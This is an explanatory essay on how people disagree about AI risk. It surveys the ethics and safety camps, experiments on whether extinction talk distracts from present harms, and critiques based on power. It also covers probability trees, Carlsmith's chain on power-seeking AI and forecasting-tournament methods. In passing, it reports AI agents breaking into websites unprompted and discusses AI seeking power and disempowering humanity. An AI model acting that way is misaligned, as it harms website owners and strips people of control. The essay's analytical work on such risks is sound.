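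Field also gave each participant one of four short readings, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. If unfamiliarity were the whole explanation, one might expect a good introduction to change more minds. But the readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect.

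### More than two camps

Many people instead distinguish researchers in "AI ethics" from those in "AI safety" or "alignment". Their quarrel became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who work on AI risks objected that the letter focused on speculation and ignored harms that companies were already causing.

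*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues against two stereotypes. In the first, people in the "ethics" camp care about bias, inequality and the mistreatment of workers, and see the problems as social. In the second, people in the "alignment" camp care about human extinction and see the problems as technical.

One of the main real differences between alignment and ethics researchers seems to be a forecast. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build machines they can't control, while ethics researchers consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Their values also differ. Alignment researchers mostly aim to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. The two groups would therefore still disagree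 about whom to help first, even if they settled the forecast.

But the groups agree on a good deal. Both attribute harm to competition and weak accountability, both doubt that companies take their responsibilities seriously, and both support many of the same policies. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. It found that ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers focused mainly on anticipating risks from more capable systems. Researchers in both fields were concerned about transparency, reproducible research and inadequate governance.

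Safety and ethics researchers tend to collaborate within their own group. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to sort 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They report that 83 percent of collaborations were between authors of the same type. Part of this result comes from classifying authors by their papers, since two people who write a paper about bias together both become more likely to count as ethics researchers. Also, 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had a mixture of safety and ethics keywords. Co-authorship is also weak evidence of what researchers believe.

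Outside universities, people disagree about what the camps are. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) describes at least three extremes: people trying to prevent doomsday, people like Marc Andreessen who want to build AI as fast as possible, and firm critics of the industry like Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, also counted three camps in 2023. They described "doomsayers", "reformers" who fight present harms, and "warriors" who talk about national security and competition with China in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, on Schneier on Security. The first two are much like Fortune's, but the third is different. Bristow and colleagues add open-source developers, regulators, libertarians and the countries where most people live.

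People don't divide neatly by political party either. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen notes that Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Justen discloses that his employer's funder is heavily involved in these disputes, and readers should probably ask about the interests behind any such guide.

Some people fit none of the camps. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, expects AI to raise productivity by only about 0.55 percent over ten years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). Although his forecast sounds like a sceptic's, he also says that only someone with their head in the sand could still call AI a "stochastic parrot", a machine that just strings together plausible words (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron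 Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*). People's forecasts also don't always predict which remedies they support. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson expects much larger productivity gains than Acemoglu does, yet both want companies to build AI that helps workers do more instead of replacing them.

The camps are real social groups but a poor guide to an individual's answers. Anyone arguing with a supposed "doomer" or "booster" would do better to ask which claims that person accepts.

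### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Even if people can answer the questions separately, attention to one may reduce attention to another. Ethics researchers often complain that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

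The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about present harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

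The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. The last column shows whether each result was still significant after they corrected for this.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
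| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines about extinction made people take existential risk more seriously and, if anything, made them slightly more worried about present harms too. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which didn't recur in the larger third one. Participants in the third experiment rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

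Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis, which groups answers that rise and fall together. Existential and present risks came out as separate factors, so ordinary people, at least, seem to treat them as two questions.

The experiments can't settle the complaint about distraction, because it is partly about institutions. A survey respondent can rate every risk 9 out of 10, but a ministry that hires five more experts on rogue systems may have no money left for experts on discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

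Institutions sometimes narrow their focus, as the *International AI Safety Report* did when it dropped bias and privacy in 2026. Nobody has shown that fear of extinction caused this. But if governments rely on the report, officials may hear less about those harms even though the public is as worried about them as before. A study of this effect would have to follow budgets, appointments and laws over several years.

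### The objection from power

Some critics think that a list of questions about AI leaves out the real dispute, which is over who holds power and who decides what everyone else talks about. Schneier and Sanders call the debate "a contest about control and power", and about how society distributes resources and holds people accountable. They advise people to look at who is speaking and whether they talk in terms of safety, ethics, security or economics, because this usually reveals the speaker's faction and sometimes what they stand to gain. For example, when the heads of large AI companies ask for regulation to stop terrorists, the rules may be so expensive to follow that smaller competitors can't survive.

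On this view, asking whether terrorists will misuse AI isn't neutral, even if the question has a factual answer. A company may benefit just from the public discussing terrorists instead of the company.

Acemoglu makes a more formal argument in a Project Syndicate essay, republished in the Oman Observer as *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024). He supposes that AGI arrives in 2040 and that no earlier system acts on its own. In 2039, then, some group of people, which he calls Corporation X, must control AI that is almost superintelligent. Corporation X could use it to destroy democracy, or could damage democracy unintentionally by enriching its shareholders until inequality became intolerable. Competition from a rival Corporation Y might only make both companies more ruthless. The safeguards inside the AI wouldn't help, because its owner could use the technology however it liked. Acemoglu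 concludes that even perfectly aligned AGI would not make people safe without much stronger control over companies and governments.

The argument shows that a danger from people could come before any danger from rogue machines, but not that the later danger is small. Scott Alexander's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (Astral Codex Ten) makes this complaint about an earlier Acemoglu essay, comparing it to the claim that nobody need worry about famine in 2100 because climate change is already causing hurricanes.

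The argument's starting date is also a problem. Acemoglu says it should move to the day AI systems start to act on their own, if that comes before AGI. But OpenAI's agents were already breaking into websites in 2026 without being told to, and a year earlier no company had AI close to superintelligent. If AI becomes independent gradually, people may never have complete control of an almost superintelligent machine. Acemoglu's simpler point still holds, because whoever controls very capable AI could do great harm with it even if it never goes rogue.

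Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejected the idea of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics in a 2023 commentary that OODA Loop excerpted, because a schism implies that the two were once a whole. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also denies that "AI" refers to any coherent set of technologies. Bender writes that people have used the idea of AI to organise how they see the world and to allocate resources.

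If Bender is right, even "How capable will AI become?" is a loaded question, because it lumps chatbots, hiring software and weapons together, and because it makes a machine the subject of the sentence and leaves out the company that built it. "What will OpenAI sell, and to whom?" would include the company. When companies warn that their products could endanger humanity, Bender regards the warnings as "unsubstantiated claims of power", a phrase that Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes from the BBC. Bender thinks the warnings draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

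Part of this is the factual claim that statements about what AI systems can do lack substance, and recent progress in mathematics counts against it. Even Acemoglu, a critic of the industry, praised AI's help in producing proofs when he spoke to Lichtenberg, so at least some of these statements have substance. Companies may still benefit from frightening people with true claims. Bristow and colleagues explain that talk of extinction can make a company's product look powerful, attract investors and recruits, and direct regulators towards distant problems.

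The critics don't form a camp of their own, either. Bender helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021, and Acemoglu now finds that view of AI absurd. Both are concerned about who controls the technology, but they disagree about how much it can do.

### Putting power on the list

One reply to the critics is that power can be a question too, such as "Will AI give a few companies or governments power that nobody else can check?" Acemoglu seems to accept this approach, since he calls the control of companies and governments "quite separate and distinct" from alignment.

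The question meets the four tests of a good split:

- **Somebody denies it.** LeCun expects many groups to be building AI at once, which should make it harder for any of them to dominate.
- **It has its own evidence.** Researchers can measure who owns the computing power, how many firms share the market and whose proposals end up in law.
- **It has its own remedies.** Schneier and Sanders want transparency rules, tougher limits on corporate power and a publicly run AI project to compete with private ones.
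- **It can be answered alone.** Acemoglu fears concentrated power while doubting that AGI is close.

It also overlaps with structural risk, but adds the possibility that somebody is seeking power on purpose.

Adding a question about corporate power answers the complaint that the list leaves power out. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint that power affects the answers to all the other questions. The companies that sell AI hold much of the best evidence about it, and outsiders don't always get that evidence in full or on time. Anthropic made redactions in the METR study, and OpenAI reported the Medicare breach late. Even with the added question, outsiders would still lack access to the companies' records, so they couldn't properly check the answers about capability and rogue systems.

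The reply also does not settle who decides which questions come first. Someone who has lost a job or a hospital place because of a biased program may see no reason to wait for experts to agree on forecasts of superintelligence. Ranking disagreements by how much resolving them would change experts' beliefs could put that person's problem near the bottom, because experts may already agree that it exists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers who avoid such tensions in the name of neutrality leave disputes over power and priorities unresolved.

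Two habits would help a little when using a list of questions. One is to write down who produced the evidence for each answer and who would gain if people believed it. The other is to ask people already living with the harms which questions are missing. A company's interest in an answer is a good reason to ask for the underlying data, though it doesn't make the answer false. Laws that require disclosure would do more than either habit to get that data.

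## Breaking a risk estimate into parts

A person's camp and their overall estimate of the risk are both poor guides to what they believe about any one question. In *We made a map of the doom debate*, Herrington reports that Yann LeCun puts the chance of extinction from AI below 0.01 percent, while Roman Yampolskiy puts it above 99.99 percent. These numbers don't show whether the two men differ most about how hard AI is to control, how soon it will be dangerous or how well people will respond. A probability tree divides an estimate into branches, so each of these judgements can have its own number.

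### A tree with one branching point

Let E be the event people fear, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years, and let A be the claim that AI makes this event more likely. Then

P(E) = P(A) × P(E|A) + P(not A) × P(E|not A)

P(A) is the probability that the claim is true, and P(E|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the claim is true. The claim is either true or false, so P(not A) is 1 − P(A).

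Two invented people, Ana and Ben, fill in the tree like this:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| P(A): AI makes a catastrophe more likely | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| P(E\|A): a catastrophe happens if so | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| P(E\|not A): a catastrophe happens if not | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| First branch | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.120 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| Second branch | 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 | 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 |
| Total | 12.8% | 2.9% |

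Ana thinks AI raises the danger in 600 of 1,000 possible futures. She expects catastrophe in 120 of those 600 and in 8 of the other 400.

Ana's total is about four times Ben's, but their disagreement about AI is larger. If the risk in a world without AI would also be 2 percent, then AI adds 10.8 percentage points to Ana's estimate and 0.9 to Ben's, a twelvefold difference. More than two-thirds of Ben's total is risk that he thinks people would face without AI.

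### The AI Safety Camp tree

On 22 May 2026, Sean Herrington and eight colleagues published a larger tree, which they had made at AI Safety Camp, a programme whose participants work on research projects in teams. Anyone can enter their own probabilities on the project's website. The team wanted a structure that people with very different views could share, so they built it from statements that are true as a matter of mathematics, like the formula above. It has four branching points:

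1. Does AI make the catastrophe more likely?
2. If it does, does most of the danger come from a single AI system or from several?
3. If it comes from a single system, does that system have an internal model of the danger? A simple missile-detection program would not, even if a nuclear power had trusted it to launch a counterattack.
4. If the system has such a model, does it expect the catastrophe? A misaligned superintelligence might, while a system that was making a mistake would not.

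At each split, only one branch divides again, so the tree has five endings. The website multiplies the probabilities along the path to each ending and adds up the results.

Adding up the probabilities of the endings only works if no two endings can both happen and together they cover every possibility. Suppose somebody gives a 5 percent chance to a catastrophe from misuse and a 6 percent chance to one from a rogue system. The total isn't necessarily 11 percent, because a rogue system might recruit a criminal who also wants the catastrophe, and that case would be counted in both figures. If such cases account for 2 points of each figure, the total is 9 percent. Misuse, accidents and rogue systems are therefore poor branches unless a rule assigns the mixed cases, for example by counting a catastrophe as misuse whenever a person intended it. The team avoided the problem by dividing each group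 of possible worlds into those that have some property and those that don't.

Having to cover every possibility also made the team notice that they had been assuming a dangerous AI must intend harm. Once they dropped that assumption, they came to think it much more likely that a powerful and otherwise well-aligned AI would cause a catastrophe by mistake. Herrington illustrates this with a chimpanzee who reasons that humans, who can fly to the moon, would never be foolish enough to change the climate of their own planet.

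Users can set the time frame, such as 30 years, and the type of catastrophe, such as an existential catastrophe, the death of everyone or the use of a bioweapon. These settings change the wording of the questions but not the numbers, so a user who switches from 30 years to 10 has to redo every estimate. Two people who want to compare their trees should agree on the settings first, to avoid the kind of confusion that the vague motion caused in the Munk debate.

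The website also accepts ranges. Suppose Ana would accept anything from 0.5 to 0.7 for P(A) and from 0.10 to 0.30 for P(E|A). Her total is 6.0 percent if both are at their lowest and 21.6 percent if both are at their highest. A second setting draws values at random many times and usually gives a narrower range, because an overestimate of one probability is often offset by an underestimate of the other. That range will be too narrow if Ana's general pessimism has raised both guesses.

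### What the tree leaves out

Several readers complained that the tree leaves out the questions they care about most. One wanted to know whether AI would advance slowly or suddenly at the critical stage, whether today's alignment methods would keep working, and whether governments would take the risk of extinction seriously. Another's estimate depended mainly on how hard alignment is and whether countries would agree to a strong enough ban. Both thought it hardly mattered whether an AI had a model of the catastrophe.

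The team replied that "AI" also covers older programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which don't understand what they are doing. They said a structure meant for everyone will contain parts that some people find meaningless and others find essential. They also pointed out that users can change the time frame, but this doesn't answer the complaint about speed. Two people can agree to consider the next 30 years and still disagree about whether AI will take weeks or decades to go from human level to far beyond it. That speed affects how much time anyone has to correct a mistake.

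The arithmetic is still correct despite these omissions. Ana can consider alignment when she chooses 0.20 for P(E|A), but others won't see how much it affected her choice. Adding a branching point for alignment would show them. Suppose she thinks alignment methods are as likely to fail as to work, and gives a 36 percent chance of catastrophe if they fail and 4 percent if they work. Then P(E|A) is 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.04, which is still 0.20. Her total stays at 12.8 percent, but readers can now see that most of it depends on alignment and compare that part of her tree with Ben's.

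The same is true of misuse. None of the four branching points is about what any human wants, so someone worried about terrorists has to divide their estimate of that risk among several endings.

One participant in the project had more basic doubts. An early version of the tree divided AI's abilities into about a dozen parts but the world around it into only two, although the harm would happen there. The participant also came to think the team was assigning probabilities to questions of definition, such as whether an AI that is merely indifferent to people counts as misaligned. The participant therefore built a different version, based on whether dangerous conditions get worse faster than people can correct them.

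The published tree still has a problem with definitions. Herrington concedes that the team argued about what it means for AI to make a catastrophe more likely. If AI makes war more likely and pandemics less likely, two people who expect the same events might still give different answers at the first branching point. They should describe those events to each other before comparing numbers.

### A chain of steps

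A tree adds up the probabilities of different routes to a catastrophe, but many arguments about AI follow one route and multiply the probabilities of its steps. The best-known example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

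| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build, at a bearable cost, AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands what power would let it do. | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build such systems. | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
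| Some of the systems in use will seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40 percent in the fifth row is the chance that AI will disempower humanity if power-seeking AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. It is not the overall chance of disempowerment. Even then, he thinks people might recover control, because disempowering everyone is far harder than doing that much damage.

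Carlsmith considers the 5 percent a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for these cases. When he tried low and high guesses for all the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1 to 40 percent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

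In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The notes he added to the report give only the new total, so readers can't see which premises he changed his mind about.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The first premise concerned systems that seemed far off in 2021, but AI already meets part of the description, since it can solve famous mathematical problems and carry out long tasks by itself. People still use the report's structure and still argue about whether a chain of premises like this can be trusted.

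### Steps that are linked

The main criticism of such chains comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the error the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a reasonable-looking probability and multiplies them into a tiny number. Yudkowsky objects that this method can make almost any outcome look unlikely, including outcomes that then happen.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each. Multiplying six halves gives 1.6 percent, which Silver rounded to 2. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent.

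Silver's low forecast in August may have been reasonable, but he was probably wrong to use the same 50 percent for the last stages. If Trump survived the first four stages, Silver's picture of the race was likely wrong, and Trump's chances at the remaining two were better than they had looked.

As a simplified example, suppose a disaster needs six steps, and the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each step has an 80 percent chance of happening in a careless world and a 20 percent chance in a careful one. Somebody who doesn't know which world they live in should give each step, taken alone, a 50 percent chance. If they multiply these chances as though the steps were independent, they get Silver's 1.6 percent.

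The right answer is about 13 percent, the average of a 26 percent chance that all six steps happen in a careless world and an almost zero chance that they do in a careful one. Each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless, so the next step becomes more likely. The second has a 68 percent chance once the first has happened, and the sixth has a nearly 80 percent chance once the other five have.

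Several of Carlsmith's premises could be linked in this way. For example, companies that release a dangerous system despite the warnings may also respond badly when it starts doing damage. To check for such links, Ana could look for a shared cause, such as how careful companies are, and split her estimate on that first. She could estimate every step assuming companies are careless, estimate them all again assuming they are careful, and then combine the two results. This is easier than imagining that five surprising things have happened and guessing how much her opinion would have changed. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an early version of Carlsmith's report, also recommends reasoning about the common cause directly.

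### Hedging at every step

Even someone who accounts for the links between steps may be reluctant to write down 95 percent for anything. Suppose each of six steps has a 95 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is then 74 percent, but a cautious person who writes 80 percent for each gets 26 percent. With twelve steps, the correct result is 54 percent and the cautious person's is 7 percent, so anyone who wants an event to look unlikely can list more steps.

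The obvious check is to merge some of the steps and estimate again. Carlsmith reduced his six premises to three, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is only weakly reassuring, because he was used to the longer version and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. Estimates from someone who had never seen the six premises would be a better test.

The forecasting company Good Judgment came closer to doing this when it asked superforecasters about Carlsmith's argument. The results appear in Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The forecasters' median probabilities for the six premises were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 percent, which multiply to 0.2 percent. Their median probability that all six were true was 1 percent, five times as high.

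Hedging may explain some of this gap, but a group's median estimates for the premises don't have to multiply to its median overall estimate, even when each member is consistent. The forecasters' 40 percent for the last premise is also hard to interpret, because Carlsmith thinks whether losing power would be a catastrophe is largely a question of ethics.

A risk estimate also depends on which outcome the chain ends in. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's chain is about avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Suppose that reaching safety requires three things: a working alignment method, its use by every leading company, and governments that don't abuse the result. If each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of safety is only 51 percent. Hedging on each step lowers the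 probability of the final outcome, which is disaster in Carlsmith's chain and safety in this one. Anyone who relies on a chain should therefore also write the opposite one and check whether the two probabilities add up to 100 percent.

### Scenarios that swell the total

A list of alternatives can push an estimate the other way. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how someone can make an event look likely by adding up many scenarios and slightly overestimating each. If ten separate scenarios each have a 1 percent chance, the total is 10 percent, but someone who feels silly writing anything below 3 percent, and so gives each scenario 3 percent, will get a total of 30 percent.

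The psychological explanation, from *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), is that people judge an event more probable when its description mentions specific ways it could happen. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) found this effect in 59 hospital doctors who were asked about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the chances of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", which they gave an average of 50 percent. The others were given three more diagnoses by name, and their average estimates for those three and "none of the above" added up to 69 percent.

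In another experiment, 52 physicians read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to more than ten years of life. The four averages should have added up to 100 percent but came to 164. When medical students considered only two outcomes, dying in hospital or leaving alive, the two averages added up to 99 percent.

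This is a point in favour of the AI Safety Camp tree, because every branching point splits in two. Its total is also a weighted average of the probabilities at its endings, so adding endings doesn't automatically make it larger. Hedging still pulls the total towards 50 percent. The website's reset button sets every value to 50 percent, so somebody who believes the risk is very small has to move a long way.

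Listing scenarios may also lower people's estimates. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told participants that everyone had a 58 percent chance of catching an infection from flea bites. Some also saw seven kinds of flea that could cause it, with a small probability for each. In this and other experiments, people judged an outcome less likely after seeing the separate probabilities, even though they had also seen the correct total. A long list of dangers that might alarm people without numbers may therefore reassure them when each danger has a small probability beside it.

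Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. Likewise, someone who lists ten ways AI could cause a catastrophe should also list, in as much detail, the ways people could prevent one, and make the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 100 percent.

### Estimates that nobody has split

Yudkowsky concludes that people should avoid multiplying stages altogether. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) disagrees. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chance that a person frozen after death will one day live again an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that each probability in it did assume the earlier steps had succeeded, and that businesses regularly estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each stage of a purchase. They do much better this way than by guessing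 the final figure. But a business can compare its estimates with its sales and correct them, which nobody can do with estimates of human extinction.

Carlsmith's reply is stronger. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, someone who estimates its probability in one go still has to consider all six, and nobody can check whether they did. Unsplit estimates are also prone to known errors. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explain that people tend to overestimate the chance that every one of several things will happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one will. A project with seven stages, each with a 90 percent chance of going well, has less than an even chance of success, though it may sound safe.

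A single overall guess can be too high or too low, just like an estimate built from parts. Rob Bensinger, commenting on Carlsmith's draft, thought its 5 percent estimate was far too low because it implies 95 percent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. His objection is a fair warning about false confidence, but we can't tell from it which premise is wrong. Carlsmith asked critics to say which of his probabilities they would change, or which routes to disaster he had left out.

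A calculation can still look more reliable than the guesses that went into it. In Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future*, an analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute warns, "Just because there's math doesn't make it right." It helps to write down a direct estimate before building the tree, and to treat any difference as a sign that one of the numbers needs work. Suppose Ana's first guess was 5 percent and her tree then gave 12.8 percent. Averaging the two would hide the inconsistency. If she keeps her other numbers, P(E|A) has to be 7 percent for the total to be 5 percent, so she has to decide whether she believes that or the 20 percent she used in the tree.

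## Finding the disagreements that would move beliefs most

Ana and Ben, the two invented forecasters, disagree about the chance of a catastrophe: Ana puts it at 12.8 percent and Ben at 2.9 percent. They disagree about whether AI makes a catastrophe more likely, P(A), and about how likely a catastrophe is if it does, P(E|A). If they have time to investigate only one of these questions, they should choose the one that could change their overall estimates more.

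### The swap test

The AI Safety Camp tree helps with this choice. Herrington says it can be used to test how sensitive a total is to each assumption and to compare one person's numbers with another's. A swap test does both. Ana replaces one of her probabilities with Ben's, keeps the others and recalculates her total.

If Ana adopts Ben's 0.05 for P(E|A), her total falls from 12.8 percent to 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 3.8 percent. If she instead adopts his 0.3 for P(A), it falls only to 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 7.4 percent. Ana's P(E|A) raises Ben's total from 2.9 to 7.4 percent, while her P(A) raises it only to 3.8 percent. For both of them, the disagreement over P(E|A) affects the total more.

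| What they agree on | Ana's total | Ben's total | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 2.9% | 9.9 |
| Ben's P(E\|A), 0.05 | 3.8% | 2.9% | 0.9 |
| Ana's P(E\|A), 0.20 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 5.4 |
| Ben's P(A), 0.3 | 7.4% | 2.9% | 4.5 |
| Ana's P(A), 0.6 | 12.8% | 3.8% | 9.0 |
| AI certainly makes a catastrophe more likely, so P(A) is 1 | 20% | 5% | 15.0 |

Because the two probabilities multiply, each disagreement's share of the gap depends on the order in which Ana adopts Ben's numbers. Adopting his P(E|A) lowers her total by 9.0 points if she does it first, but by only 4.5 if she has already adopted his P(A). Averaging over the two orders attributes 6.75 points of the gap to P(E|A) and 3.15 to P(A).

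The last row of the table shows how agreeing on one point can widen a gap. Ana and Ben both give 2 percent if AI adds no danger, so all their remaining disagreement is about the worlds where it does. The more likely they both think those worlds are, the more that disagreement separates their overall estimates. If they agreed on any P(A) above 0.66, they would end up further apart than they began.

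Disagreements can also cancel out, so that two people seem to agree. Suppose Cara thinks AI probably adds no danger, with P(A) at 0.2, but would be terrible if it did, with P(E|A) at 0.56. Like Ana, she puts the probability of E at 2 percent if AI adds no danger, so her total is also 12.8 percent. If Ana then persuaded her that P(A) is 0.6, Cara's total would rise to 34.4 percent, 21.6 points above Ana's.

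In a swap test, we assume that one person accepts the other's estimate, but there may be no evidence that could persuade them to. To plan research, people also need to know which observable events would change their estimates.

### How far an answer would move one person

The Forecasting Research Institute measures this with the value of information. Let U be the event people ultimately care about, such as an existential catastrophe by 2100, and let C be a possible crux, an earlier event that people will be able to check. Then

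value of information = P(C) × KL[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × KL[P(U|not C), P(U)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For a new estimate *p* and an old estimate *q*,

KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* × log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

with logarithms to base 10. It is zero if the estimate stays the same. The formula therefore weights each possible change of mind by how likely the person thinks it is.

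The institute gives the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and the chance of the crux at 20 percent. If the crux happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7 percent. These numbers are consistent because their weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, is 25. Anyone who expects to become less worried on average should already be less worried.

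The divergence is 0.0536 for the large fall and 0.0025 for the small rise, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. Because that figure means little by itself, the institute compares it with the value of asking an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen, which is 0.244 for this person. The crux is therefore worth about 5 percent of that maximum.

Using logarithms gives small changes near zero more weight than subtraction would. The institute wanted this because it thinks a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent is often more significant than one from 15 to 18 percent.

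An alarming event can have a low value of information if it is unlikely enough. The institute asked one group of sceptics about two AI disasters within three years, the second larger than the first. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1.3 percent if this happened by 2030, but thought it had only a 0.25 percent chance of happening. The institute calls such an event a red flag, which is worth watching for even though sceptics don't expect to learn much from waiting to see whether it happens.

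### How far an answer would narrow a gap

A question can be very informative to two people without bringing them closer together. The value of discrimination measures whether it would. If two people's estimates are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is

D = KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*)

and the value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer:

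value of discrimination = D now − [P(C) × D if C happens + P(not C) × D if it doesn't]

The two people may also disagree about P(C). To combine their probabilities, the institute converts each into odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), multiplies the two odds, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability. A crux with a positive value is convergent, meaning it should narrow the gap, and a crux with a negative value is divergent.

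Suppose Ana and Ben could find out whether AI makes a catastrophe more likely. Their odds of a yes are 1.5 and 0.43, and the geometric mean of those odds gives a probability of 44.5 percent. If the answer is yes, the gap between them grows from 9.9 to 15 points. If it is no, both say 2 percent and the gap vanishes. Weighted by the probability of each answer, the average gap is 6.7 points. The question is therefore a convergent crux that would close about a third of the gap on average, on either the plain or the logarithmic measure, even though a yes would widen it.

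### What eight weeks of argument changed

The institute developed these measures after a disappointing tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters did little to persuade each other. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. It rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. For any AI catastrophe, including extinction, the figures were 12 and 2.13 percent.

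Critics suggested that the participants had not engaged with each other enough, or that many superforecasters had never encountered the best arguments for worry. The institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

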